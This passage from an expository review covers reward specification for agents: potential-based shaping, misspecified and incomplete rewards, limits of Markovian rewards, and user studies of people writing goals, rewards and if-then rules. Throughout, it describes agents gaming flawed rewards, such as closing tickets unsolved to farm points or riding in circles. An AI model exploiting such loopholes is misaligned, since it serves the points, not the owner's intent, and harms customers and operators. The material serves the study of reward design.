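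The loop can't be found from the reward rules alone, because the rules don't include the fact that unsolved tickets reopen. A program given this fact can compute the optimal policy and show it to the owner, but it can't treat every loop that earns points as a mistake. A robot that earns a point for each cup of coffee it delivers is supposed to keep repeating its loop. The help desk's rules do contain a clue to what the owner wants, since an owner who awards 3 points for solving a ticket and 1 for closing it presumably prefers solving. A checker that uses this clue treats part of the specification as evidence of intent, as TrigGen did with the actions of openHAB rules.

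Professional researchers have also created loops of this kind by accident. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 account by Randløv and Alstrøm, who were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that earns extra points for getting the ball. These points can add up to more than the robot earns from scoring goals.

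In each case somebody rewarded a step towards the goal as if it were worth having for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) puts this mistake into a formula. Let r be the true reward, and let V\* be the value of a state, meaning the discounted reward that an agent can expect from there if it acts optimally. A written reward r̂ conflates the two if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*

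for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The larger β is, the more the written reward pays for being in a promising position. The paper analyses a simple environment in which even a slight conflation leads to severe misalignment. The point for closing a ticket is a mistake of this general kind if the owner cares about closed tickets only because they usually mean solved problems.

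### A bonus that cannot pay for going in circles

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that guides an agent without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

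At the help desk, this bonus would replace the point for closing a ticket. If a closed ticket has potential 1 and an open one has potential 0, closing an unsolved ticket earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. When the ticket reopens, the agent gets 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which counts as −0.9 because it comes one step later. Each loop of closing and reopening therefore adds 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If solving the problem still earns 3, solving it is now the better policy.

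The potentials of the states in between cancel on any path, because the agent gives back on leaving a state whatever potential it gained by entering. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, write the discounted total of the bonuses over T steps as γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. States that end the task must have potential 0, since the agent would otherwise keep the bonus for entering them. The total for a finished task is then −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent took, so the bonuses cannot make one policy better than another.

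Designers can also safely multiply all the rewards by the same positive number. But Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of added bonus may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed over time.

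A simpler repair would be to give the closing point only once per ticket. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, notes that a one-time bonus cannot build up but can still change which course of action scores best. At the help desk, the agent could close the ticket unsolved, take the point and solve the problem two steps later. If the late solution still earned the full 3 points, the total would be 1 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.43, more than the 3 points for solving the problem straight away. The customer would get help later than necessary.

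Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested both kinds of bonus on a simulated agent that must cross a small grid to reach a goal and can see only nearby squares. In 20 runs, they rewarded it for each step closer to the goal without penalizing steps back, and it never learned the task. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares could earn a discounted total of about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

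The results for potential-based bonuses were mixed. On a grid divided by a line of lava, the agent learned faster when the potential followed the shortest walkable path. A potential based on straight-line distance was not clearly better than no bonus, and the agent died in the lava more than twice as often early in training. The potentials were negative along the way and zero wherever the task ended, including in the lava. Halfway along the path, stepping into lava therefore brought an immediate bonus of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The bonuses still cancelled over a whole episode, so dying was never the optimal policy. But an agent that is still learning doesn't yet have the optimal policy, so a business that let one practise on real customers would suffer the consequences of its early mistakes.

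Shaping also requires the author to decide whether the point for closing a ticket is only a hint or a reward in its own right. A manager whose own pay depends on closed tickets might want to keep it as a reward. If it is only a hint, someone has to give every state a suitable potential, which is hard for a person who has never programmed.

### Misspecified, underspecified and overspecified rewards

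In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) give exact definitions of the ways a stated objective can differ from what its writer wants, as groundwork for an experiment with people who are not AI experts. They assume that the writer has in mind one particular trace, which is the sequence of states and actions the agent goes through, and that chance does not affect the results of actions. A reward function assigns points to pairs of a fact and an action, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding a suitcase.

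- An objective is correctly specified if the target trace can result from an optimal policy. Otherwise it is misspecified.
- It is underspecified if other traces can also result from optimal policies.
- It is overspecified if it is not underspecified and a smaller objective would single out the target trace just as well. For a reward function, size means the number of pairs with points other than zero.

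A small invented example shows the differences. A robot stands beside a suitcase and can pick it up, put it down or end the task. Its owner wants it to pick up the suitcase and then end the task. The discount factor is again 0.9.

| Reward | Optimal behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for ending the task while holding the suitcase | Pick it up and end the task (45 points) | Correct, with nothing to spare |
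| 50 for each time it picks up the suitcase | Pick it up and put it down for ever (about 263 points) | Misspecified |
| No points for anything | Anything at all (0 points) | Underspecified |
| 50 for ending the task while holding the suitcase, and 10 for picking it up | Pick it up and end the task (55 points) | Overspecified |

The extra 10 points in the last row are harmless at that size. Picking the suitcase up and putting it down forever earns 10/(1 − 0.81), about 52.6, slightly less than the 55 earned by the intended behaviour. If the owner had written 11, the loop would earn about 57.9 and the intended behaviour 56, so her reward function would be misspecified. Rani and colleagues warn that overspecification can keep a system from finding creative solutions. The suitcase example suggests a further danger, that each unnecessary reward gives the author another number to get wrong.

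A reward function that gives no points for anything counts as correct under these definitions, because it makes every policy optimal, including the intended one. Rani and colleagues use this fact to prove that rewards can express some behaviour that goals cannot, such as an unnecessary detour. Their proof shows only that a reward function can allow the detour, because the one they use would not lead an agent to choose the detour over anything else.

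The definitions assume a single target trace, which means that I, the set of behaviours the author wants, has exactly one member. This assumption also makes the definition of underspecification strict. A reward function that lets the robot leave by either of two doors counts as underspecified even if the owner would be equally happy with either.

### What happens to things the reward leaves out

A missing rule allows unwanted behaviour that the agent may never engage in, but a reward function can give the agent a reason to engage in it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when a reward function does this in a mathematical model of a person and a robot.

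The person cares about L features of the world, called attributes in the model, and her satisfaction (her utility, U) rises whenever any of them rises. She gives the robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot's score rises with each one included. Increasing any attribute uses up some of a limited supply of resources.

As long as any attribute that the person left out of the reward is above its lowest possible level, the robot can improve its score by reducing that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one that counts. So the robot can settle on a final state only when every omitted attribute is at its lowest level.

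An invented example shows how this can first raise the person's utility and then lower it. A shop has 10 hours of staff time a day to divide between answering customers (a hours) and checking for fraud (b hours), and its owner's utility is √a + √b. Her agent's reward depends only on answering. At first, staff spend 2 hours answering and 8 checking, which gives a utility of about 4.24. As the agent shifts time towards answering, her utility rises to about 4.47, at 5 hours each, and then falls to about 3.16, when nobody checks for fraud. An owner who judged the reward function by its first results would have been pleased with it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their own example, a system that ranks content for users using two of the four things its designer cares about.

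Their main theorem says that the loss can be as large as anyone cares to name. However low a utility u somebody picks, a robot that fully optimises an incomplete objective will eventually bring the person's utility down to u or below, given two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad for the person.
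- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The shop fails the second condition. Nobody can spend fewer than zero hours checking for fraud, so the owner's utility never drops below 3.16.

The result also assumes that the attributes compete for resources. If the staff had hours to spare, more answering would not mean less checking. The robot's score must also keep rising as the attributes in its objective rise. The 5-point bonus for a refund paid within a minute does not meet this condition, because a refund in one second earns no more than a refund in fifty. The agent could spend the remaining time on a fraud check without losing anything, although the bonus gives it no reason to. Many rules that people would naturally write have thresholds like this, and the theorem does not cover them.

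Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways to avoid the loss. In one, the robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was. If its objective also ranks the remaining attributes as the person does, any increase in its score benefits her. They concede that this is hard to do when nobody has listed the omitted attributes.

The other way is for the person to revise the objective as the robot works, always naming the attributes that matter most to her at the time. This guarantees an improvement if the robot works slowly enough for her to keep up and never wastes resources. If the robot might waste resources, the best result she can guarantee is no change, which she gets by switching it off at once. The shop owner would have to notice that fraud checks were disappearing and rewrite the reward function before the middle of the decline.

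### What no reward function of the usual kind can express

In a Markov decision process, the reward depends on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. Abel and colleagues proved that for some tasks no such reward function exists. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

The shop owner could run into the same obstacle. Suppose she does not mind whether her agent pays refunds in cash or in store credit, as long as it treats everyone alike. For "cash for everyone" and "credit for everyone" to both be optimal, cash and credit must each be a best action with every customer. But then an agent that gives cash to one customer and credit to the next is also choosing a best action every time, so no choice of points can make both of her policies optimal without making the mixture optimal too.

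*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition under which some reward function makes a given set of policies, and no others, optimal. It must be possible to define the set by listing the acceptable actions in each state and accepting every policy that uses only listed actions. So no reward function can make a random choice the only optimal policy. An owner who wants her agent to send a random tenth of refunds to a human inspector could make sending a refund and not sending it equally good, but then an agent that never sent any would do just as well.

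The usual remedy is to include more of the past in the state. If the state records how the agent paid the first refund, an ordinary reward function can favour paying the rest in the same way. Toro Icarte and colleagues do this with what they call a reward machine, a small diagram of stages, each with its own rewards. In one example, a robot earns nothing for reaching an office until it has picked up coffee, and then earns a point for delivering it. A reward machine could also give the closing point only the first time the agent closes a ticket. Because it has a fixed number of stages, it can count only up to a set limit.

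Abel and colleagues also give a method that decides, for any finite environment, whether a suitable reward function exists, and constructs one if it does. The method runs in polynomial time, so the computation does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Its answer holds only for the environments given to it. For some tasks, two environments each have a suitable reward function, but no single function works in both. The method also needs a list of every policy that the person writing the reward would accept, so she has to know and state her whole intent beforehand.

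## Experiments in which people write goals and rewards

The theory explains how a reward function can go wrong, but not how often people write faulty ones or which mistakes they make. Two studies from 2025 tested this with participants who mostly had no training in AI. Both used simulated robots, and the researchers set the tasks, so they knew what each participant was trying to express and could count the errors. An experiment published in 2023 gave specialists in reinforcement learning a similar exercise. None of the participants were operators writing for their own agents.

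### Four ways to program a household robot

Ayalew and colleagues compared their two block interfaces for a household robot, described earlier, with two older ways of programming it. They recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Of the 474 people who finished the study, the researchers removed 53 who handed in empty programs and 12 who failed an attention check, leaving 409. If some of the 53 gave up because the work was too hard, removing them made the success rates slightly too high. About a third of the 409 had some programming experience, such as a course or tutorial, and 7.6% had some experience of reinforcement learning.

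Each participant used one of four interfaces, assigned at random, and tried three of ten tasks:

- Sequential programming: the user lists the robot's steps in order and can add loops and conditions.
- If-then rules: the user writes a set of rules that each name an event, sometimes a state, and an action.
- Goals only: the user states goals and gives each a priority.
- Full specification: the user does the same, and also chooses the robot's possible actions and the relevant features of the world.

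With the last two interfaces, high, medium and low priority meant rewards of 5, 3 and 1 points. Everyone first worked through a tutorial with three practice tasks. They could also watch a simulation of the robot following their program.

The easiest task was to send the robot from the bedroom to the kitchen. In other tasks, it had to bring coffee to a person who might be in any room, clear an unknown number of toys out of the kitchen, or stay in the kitchen while avoiding a person who wandered about. The researchers then ran every program. If the task involved chance, they ran the program five times from different starting positions and counted it as correct only if it worked every time.

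| Interface | Correct programs | Average length in blocks | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential programming | 72% | 6.2 | 4.12 |
| If-then rules | 68% | 10.2 | 4.31 |
| Goals only | 60% | 2.8 | 4.05 |
| Full specification | 51% | 8.7 | 3.63 |

Full specification did significantly worse than each of the other three methods, and sequential programming did significantly better than goals only. The other differences in correctness could be due to chance. Ayalew and colleagues describe performance with goals only as similar to performance with the two older methods. That is fair for if-then rules, but less so for sequential programming, which was 12 points ahead of goals only.

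People who stated only goals wrote by far the shortest programs, but two in five of those programs were wrong. They were fairly confident that they had completed the tasks correctly, with an average rating of about 4 out of 5. The averages do not show whether people who made mistakes were as confident as those who did not, but a rating this high suggests that many who made mistakes did not notice them.

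Goals had an advantage when there were many possibilities to cover. If a toy may be in any of several rooms, a person writing if-then rules has to cover each room, while a person writing a goal just has to say where the toy should end up. On a task of this kind, participants did significantly better with goals only than with if-then rules. On a simpler task chosen for comparison, they did significantly worse with goals only than with either if-then rules or sequential programming. Ayalew and colleagues later write that participants also did better with goals only than with sequential programming when there were many possibilities, but they report a significant difference only from if-then rules.

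### The mistakes behind the faulty programs

Ayalew and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by type. For each interface, the table shows how many people made each type of mistake, and their share of all the people counted as making a mistake with that interface.

| Interface | People counted | Main mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | 40 | Conflicting rules: 13 (32.5%); missing rules: 12 (30%); wrong event: 9 (22.5%); wrong state: 4 (10%) |
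| Full specification | 53 | Omitted states or actions: 26 (49%); steps listed as goals: 20 (38%); goal that fails from the robot's viewpoint: 12 (23%); unclear priorities: 12 (23%) |
| Goals only | 50 | Steps listed as goals: 17 (34%); unclear priorities: 15 (30%); goal that fails from the robot's viewpoint: 10 (20%); misuse of "and": 6 (12%) |

One person could make several of these mistakes, and the shares for full specification add up to well over 100%. The shares seem to be percentages of people rather than of programs, since the paper words most of them that way. If the four groups were about the same size, the people who used if-then rules wrote about 300 programs, and nearly 100 of those were wrong.

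People who programmed step by step made a different kind of error, mostly with loops. On the two tasks that never end, such as avoiding a person, 10 of the 27 people whose programs failed used no loop, and 8 gave a loop the wrong condition. They chose sensible actions but failed to say how long the robot should keep doing them.

Conflicting rules and missing rules were about equally common. A missing rule counted as an error only because the researchers had said what the robot was supposed to do, so a checking program that didn't know the task could find only the conflicts. When two rules conflicted, the robot's behaviour varied from one run to the next, and participants found the problem hard to track down. Several people also chose the wrong event or state, and often seemed to confuse events with states.

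The most common mistake with full specification was leaving out an action or a feature of the world that the robot needed. Someone might ask for coffee to be delivered and forget to include "pick up the coffee" among the permitted actions. Software can often detect this, because no sequence of the permitted actions leads to the goal. The goals-only interface prevents the mistake by including every action and feature, which the software can do without knowing what the user wants. Correctness was 9 points higher with that interface.

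It could not fill in the priorities. One of the ten tasks was to keep the robot in the kitchen unless the person was there. Suppose a user marks both "be in the kitchen" and "be away from the person" as high priority, so that each is worth 5 points a moment. When the person walks in, the robot earns 5 points a moment whether it stays or leaves. If it stays, it will earn 10 as soon as the person goes, but if it leaves, it must first walk back. The robot therefore never does better by leaving, so it stays in the kitchen even when the person is there.

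Joining the two wishes with "and" in a single goal doesn't help, because the robot then earns points only when it is alone in the kitchen. Once the person is there, the robot earns nothing wherever it goes, so it again has no reason to leave. Some participants made this mistake because they did not distinguish "and" from an order of priority.

The figure of 15 people with unclear priorities may understate the problem. Only one task required an order of priority, and each participant got three of the ten tasks, so probably only about 30 people in the goals-only group had to set one. On that estimate, half of them failed to make the order clear. No program could have found these mistakes, or the shop owner's missing time limit, from the goals alone.

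Goals that failed from the robot's viewpoint did so because the simulated robot could sense only the room it was in and had no memory. In the task of clearing toys out of the kitchen, for example, the user considers the job done when the robot puts the last toy down in the playroom, but from there the robot cannot observe that the kitchen is empty. A goal that works has to put the robot back in the kitchen with no toys in view, which is an unnatural requirement for someone who only wants a tidy floor. Software that has a description of the robot's sensors could find some of these goals without asking the user. Ayalew and colleagues suggest giving the robot a memory and knowledge of the whole house, so that people would no longer need to write goals in this form.

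### Writing the steps instead of the end state

With both goal interfaces, some people mistakenly list the steps of a task as if each were a goal. To have coffee delivered, for example, a user might write three goals, which are to be in the kitchen, to hold the coffee, and to have the coffee reach the person. This is how someone would explain the job to a new helper, but the robot earns points for each goal. If holding the coffee and having delivered it are both worth 5 points a moment, the robot gains nothing by handing over the cup.

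Rani and colleagues found the same habit in an experiment where it had a different effect. They too recruited through Prolific, and 15 people took part in the main writing study. Each watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that collected a passenger and charged its battery. For each video, participants wrote a goal and a set of rewards that would produce the behaviour shown, choosing from about six facts and four or five actions. They wrote 45 goals and 45 reward functions in total.

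Five of the 15 participants had taken a course in AI, and nine described their knowledge of AI as intermediate or better. Rani and colleagues call the participants non-experts, which fits most of them, but they were probably better prepared than the average shop owner.

| Result in the main study | Goals | Reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with nothing to spare | 2 (4%) | 1 (2%) |
| Correct but overspecified | 6 (13%) | 16 (36%) |
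| Counted as correct but underspecified | – | 4 (9%) |
| Wrong | 37 (82%) | 24 (53%) |

Rani and colleagues had expected people to do better with goals, but they did worse. A goal in this study was a list of facts that must all be true when the task ends. Most of the wrong goals contained facts that are true during the task but not at the end of it. In the suitcase video, the robot picks up the suitcase, carries it and puts it down. Many participants included "the robot is holding the suitcase" in the goal. No sequence of actions could reach such a goal, because the robot cannot be holding a suitcase that it has put down.

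The paper is inconsistent about what was wrong with the goals. Its summary table labels all the wrong goals as subsets of the right answer, which would mean that people had left facts out, but the text says that 75% of them had incorrect facts added. The text is more likely to be right, because it also explains how the added facts cause the failure. However, it gives the share with facts left out as "0.027%", which is impossible with only 37 wrong goals. The intended figure was probably 2.7%, which is one goal in 37.

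A planning program could have caught many of these mistakes by searching for a way to make all the listed facts true at once, finding none, and reporting that the goal was unreachable. That report would be correct for every user who wanted the robot to finish its task. If the program also tried to repair the goal, the repair could be wrong, because the list alone doesn't show whether the user wanted the robot to end up holding the suitcase or to have put it down.

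The same habit did less harm when people wrote rewards. A robot can get points both for holding the suitcase along the way and for leaving it at its destination, and if the point values are right, it still does both. This is why 16 of the 21 reward functions that counted as correct could contain more rewards than they needed. However, Rani and colleagues used tasks in which, they say, the agent could not get stuck in a loop. The theory of rewards shows that an agent that can collect an intermediate reward repeatedly may never finish the job, so the study left out the situation in which unnecessary rewards are most dangerous.

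Part of the gap in error rates between goals and reward functions also came from the scoring. The researchers compared each goal with a list of correct facts, but judged each reward function by the behaviour it produced. A goal that left out a fact counted as wrong, while an underspecified reward function, which allowed other behaviour as well as the intended behaviour, counted as correct. If the four underspecified reward functions are counted as wrong, the error rate for reward functions rises from 53% to 62%, compared with 82% for goals.

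### Two follow-ups that closed the gap

Rani and colleagues suspected that people had not noticed which facts stopped being true during the videos. They made new versions with animations that showed when a fact became false, and reran the study with five people. This time, 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 reward functions were correct. The share of wrong goals fell from 82% to 27%. Although five people is a very small sample, the large drop suggests that many participants in the main study knew what the robot should do but misunderstood what the list of facts was for.

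In another follow-up, 15 people wrote goals and rewards for the suitcase task alone. They could attach points to facts but not to actions. Ten of the 15 goals and ten of the 15 reward functions were correct. Rani and colleagues conclude that people find rewards harder to write when they cannot attach them to actions. The results do not clearly support this conclusion, because a larger share of the reward functions were correct than in the main study, where less than half were. The two results are hard to compare, though, because the main study also included tasks with blocks and cars.

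The groups in these experiments were too small to show that people write goals and rewards equally well, but the results are evidence against the common assumption that goals are much safer. Most correct answers in the main study, and all correct answers in the follow-ups, included more than was necessary. People in the main study rarely left anything out of a goal.

### Preference, effort and self-assessment

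Participants much preferred writing goals, although they did worse with them in the main study. Of the 15 participants, 87% found goals easier to write and 73% found them more intuitive. They took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 seconds to write a reward function. They rated the mental effort at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards. Both differences were statistically significant. In an earlier pilot with three people, one described the goal interface as "fun, like playing."

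Participants also rated their own performance, at 14.2 out of 20 for goals and 10.2 for rewards. If a higher number means better performance, as the study's other ratings suggest, they thought they had done better with goals, even though they got four out of five of those answers wrong. A business that asks its staff which of two interfaces they like could therefore pick the worse one.

In the reverse exercise, a separate group of 15 people saw a correct goal or reward function and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They took about equally long with goals and rewards.

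Both groups worked with the same three kinds of task, so people seem much better at reading a specification than at writing one, but the reading task was easier. Its specifications contained no errors, and one of the three videos was always the right answer. People checking their own drafts have to find faults in something they believe is correct, without three possible outcomes to choose from. Still, the result shows that the participants could follow how points lead to behaviour, at least in a small example, so a failure to understand rewards does not fully explain their trouble with writing them.

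### How reinforcement-learning experts did

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to teach an agent a simple game. The participants, from four American research universities, were 17 doctoral students, one postdoctoral researcher, and 12 master's students and advanced undergraduates. To qualify, they had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a class that covered it in depth. They were experts compared with the participants in the two 2025 studies, but few had long careers behind them.

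The agent lives for 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should eat as often as possible, but it cannot eat when it is thirsty. At each step, there is a 10% chance that it becomes thirsty. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. They could train agents, watch them play, and see graphs of both the true score and the score under their own rewards.

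A simple solution is to give 1 point whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Every algorithm on offer could learn from those rewards. Yet 97% of the experts added other rewards or penalties, such as a reward for quenching thirst.

Booth and colleagues checked each final reward function by computing its optimal policy in all twelve arrangements of food and water. Of the 30 participants, 14 (47%) had written rewards that led to the intended behaviour in every arrangement. Most of the other reward functions failed only in the harder arrangements, since 83% of all the reward functions worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners. A participant who tested her agent only in an easy arrangement could have missed the fault. The first twelve participants had a larger grid, and only four of them succeeded, so the researchers made the grid smaller for the rest.

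The main cause was judging each situation by itself, which 83% of the experts described doing as they worked. They ranked the four combinations of hunger and thirst from best to worst and gave them numbers in that order. One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The optimal policy for these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks reasonable.

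A rough calculation shows why. In the hardest arrangement on the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that stays at the water earns about 0.3 points a step. If it goes to the food, it earns 1 point for each step it spends eating, 0.7 more than at the water. On average it becomes thirsty after about ten steps, so it gains about 7 extra points from the meal. It then walks back hungry and thirsty, and each step leaves it 1.3 points worse off than staying at the water. Over nine steps, that is a loss of 11.7 points, more than it gained from the meal.

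Only 30% of the experts mentioned how rewards add up over time, although all of them had studied a field that centers on that sum. Booth and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Knox and Stone that found the same short-sightedness in non-experts who trained an agent by rewarding it as it acted.

The extra points for quenching thirst resemble the participants' facts about holding suitcases, because both reward a step on the way to the goal. Professionals may reward intermediate steps because, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* notes, this can speed up learning, whereas the participants in the 2025 studies seem to have been describing the steps of a task in order.

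### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

A reward function can encode the task correctly and still produce a bad agent, because the learning algorithm may not find the optimal policy in the time available. Designers usually adjust the reward values until training goes well. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 22 had refined their most recent reward function by trial and error, and seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole in it. Trial and error risks overfitting, which means that the values come to suit one algorithm and its settings.

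The researchers looked for overfitting among the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice worked in at least the easy arrangements. They used three standard algorithms to train new agents on every reward function these experts had tried. For 15 of them (68%), an earlier attempt did much better than the final choice with at least one of the algorithms. One expert tried rewards with which an algorithm scored a total of 138,092 over its training, then submitted others with which the same algorithm scored 1,031.

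Overfitting is easy to find with that measure, because a result from one algorithm is enough. When the researchers instead averaged the scores over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 experts (46%) had passed over a clearly better attempt.

The researchers also tested 5,196 reward functions they had created, using a single algorithm under different settings. How well a reward function did with a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to how well it did with 0.8. When a person writes rewards but doesn't choose the algorithm, the company that supplies the software would set the discount factor. If the company changed it, the same rewards could produce a much better or worse agent.

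### What the comparison says about expertise

In the main study by Rani and colleagues, 53% of reward functions were wrong, and 53% of the experts in the study by Booth and colleagues also failed. The two studies set different tasks, so the matching figures do not show that training makes no difference. The experts had a harder task, with random events and an agent that could earn points by going nowhere, and their rewards had to work in twelve arrangements. Participants in the study by Rani and colleagues had to reproduce one behaviour from one starting point in a world without random events. However, the experts could train an agent and watch what it did, and they had most of an hour for one problem.

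The comparison does show that training is not enough to prevent these mistakes, even on a grid of sixteen squares. Booth, an author of both papers, said in her 2025 talk that experts "are bad at writing reward functions". The evidence for this comes from one game and 30 people, most of them students. None of these studies gave beginners and experts the same task and scored them in the same way, so we can't tell from them how much expertise helps.

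Many professionals now have language models write the rewards. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), rewards written this way typically do far better than human ones. But in tests where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, the two people who rated the nine high-scoring policies (of 67 trained) found all nine unnatural. The models also need someone to describe the task. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, found that giving a model an extremely detailed description of the desired rewards often brought its reward function no closer to them than giving it no description. The researchers supplied those descriptions themselves, so an author's omissions cannot explain the failures.

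### What an assigned task can and cannot reveal

Because the researchers chose the tasks, they could count errors that no checker could find in the rules alone. For example, they knew a robot was supposed to leave the kitchen when the person came in, so they could mark equal priorities as wrong.

The same design makes omissions, an important kind of error, rare. The shop owner may have left out her 30-day limit on refunds because she didn't think of it. A participant who has just watched a video, and who sees every relevant fact listed on the screen, is much less likely to overlook one. This may be why people in the study by Rani and colleagues added so many facts and omitted so few. The researchers had predicted that people would more often say too little than too much. That could still be true of people who write about their own homes and businesses and have to come up with the relevant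 facts themselves.

An assigned task can also create errors. Asking people to watch a robot and then specify what it did encourages them to retell the video, including the moment when it holds the suitcase, whereas a person who wants her own suitcase moved starts from where she wants it to be. Wrong goals fell steeply after the animations were added, which suggests that the exercise's format caused many of the original mistakes. The household study is better evidence for the habit of writing steps, because its participants worked from written tasks such as delivering coffee, and about a third of those who made mistakes with goals only still listed the steps.

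The worlds were also very small. Ayalew and colleagues used a house with four rooms and a handful of objects, and Rani and colleagues used only six or seven facts so that participants could go through them all. Real work involves many more, and errors that were rare in these small worlds may be common there. The participants had learned their interface only minutes before, so some of their errors might have faded with practice. Ayalew and colleagues list learning over a longer period as future work.

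No participant in these studies wrote instructions for a language model. The software treated what people wrote as an unordered list of facts, even when they had a sequence in mind. A language model that reads "pick up the suitcase, take it to the door and put it down" would very likely treat the words as a sequence. Listing the steps may therefore do little harm when an operator writes in plain language, but she still needs to say how to choose between competing goals, such as speed and a manager's approval.

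## Experiments in which people write, read and repair if-then rules

People who write if-then rules have to say exactly when something should happen, though they don't have to rank goals or choose points. Experiments since 2015 have tested three abilities this requires: writing a rule that expresses a wish, predicting what a rule will do, and noticing when a rule does not do what its writer wanted. Someone who misunderstands a trigger may write a faulty rule, misjudge its behaviour for the same reason, and not notice the mistake until the rule fails.

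Most participants came from websites that pay people to take part in research, and many had never programmed. As in the experiments with goals and rewards, the researchers usually supplied the tasks or the rules.

### Predicting when an action starts and ends

In the first of two experiments, Huang and Cakmak showed short rules to 60 people in the United States, 32 of whom had never programmed. The participants chose from a list when each action would start and end.

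The 60 participants mostly agreed about events. When the trigger was a single event, such as the doorbell ringing, 76% of answers had the action start at once. Their answers about states depended on the state. Given "if it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm", 46 thought the action could start at any time during that hour. Given "if it is raining", only 6 thought it could start at any time during the rain, and the others expected it when the rain began or within ten minutes. A platform that treats these two triggers alike because they have the same grammatical form will surprise many of its users with one or the other.

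People disagreed more about triggers with two parts. For a rule that runs if it turns 10:00 am and the doorbell rings, only 7% said that the action would not happen. Another 55% said that both events had to happen at the same moment, which is the literal meaning, but it is unclear whether they realised how rarely that occurs. Most of the rest allowed a gap of a minute or more. For a rule that runs if it is raining and the time is between three and four o'clock, 38% expected the action at any time while both were true, and 30% expected it as soon as both became true. Whichever of these two conventions a platform adopted, it would have contradicted what most of these people expected.

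Participants also disagreed about whether an action undoes itself. When an event turned on the lights, 56% of answers said that the lights would stay on. When a state turned them on, only 33% did. (The paper's text words the second figure as the share who expected the lights to go off, but its chart shows the opposite.)

*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* reports an experiment in which 153 online participants predicted what prewritten if-then rules would do. Each participant worked with one of several ways of expressing time in a rule. Half of the rules contained a bug from one of ten classes. For most of the classes, participants found it harder to predict a rule's behaviour when the bug was present.

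That result is partly due to the choice of bugs. Some of the classes concern users' mistaken expectations, so people mispredict those rules almost by definition. Even so, the result limits what an author can gain by rereading her own work, because people predict less accurately when a rule is faulty, which is when she most needs to be accurate. The participants who were so good at reading goals and rewards saw only correct ones.

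### Writing a rule about arriving on time

In their second experiment, Huang and Cakmak had 42 new participants write rules for five tasks. They built an interface for this that looked like IFTTT but let people combine several triggers. Of the participants, 22 had never programmed and 17 had programmed a little.

In one task, the participant's work starts at 9:00, and she wants to send herself an email on days when she gets there on time. Half of the participants (21 of 42) wrote a rule that begins "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am". What such a rule does depends on whether the platform treats each half as an event or a state:

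| How the platform treats the two halves | She arrives at 8:40 | She arrives 30 seconds after 9:00 | She arrives at 9:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving is an event, and 9:00 is an event | No email | No email | No email |
| Arriving is an event, and 9:00 is a state that lasts a minute | No email | Email, although she is late | No email |
| Being at work is a state, and 9:00 is an event | Email at 9:00 | No email | No email |
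| Being at work is a state, and 9:00 is a state that lasts a minute | Email at 9:00, perhaps repeated for a minute | Email, although she is late | No email |

She wants the results in the third row. The interface followed the first row, so the rule would almost never run. It offered "I arrive at work" and "I am currently at work" next to each other, so participants had probably seen both. Huang and Cakmak suggest that people may think of arriving as becoming true in the morning and staying true all day. Someone who thinks this way has written a rule that correctly expresses what she wants, but has misunderstood what "arrive" means on the platform.

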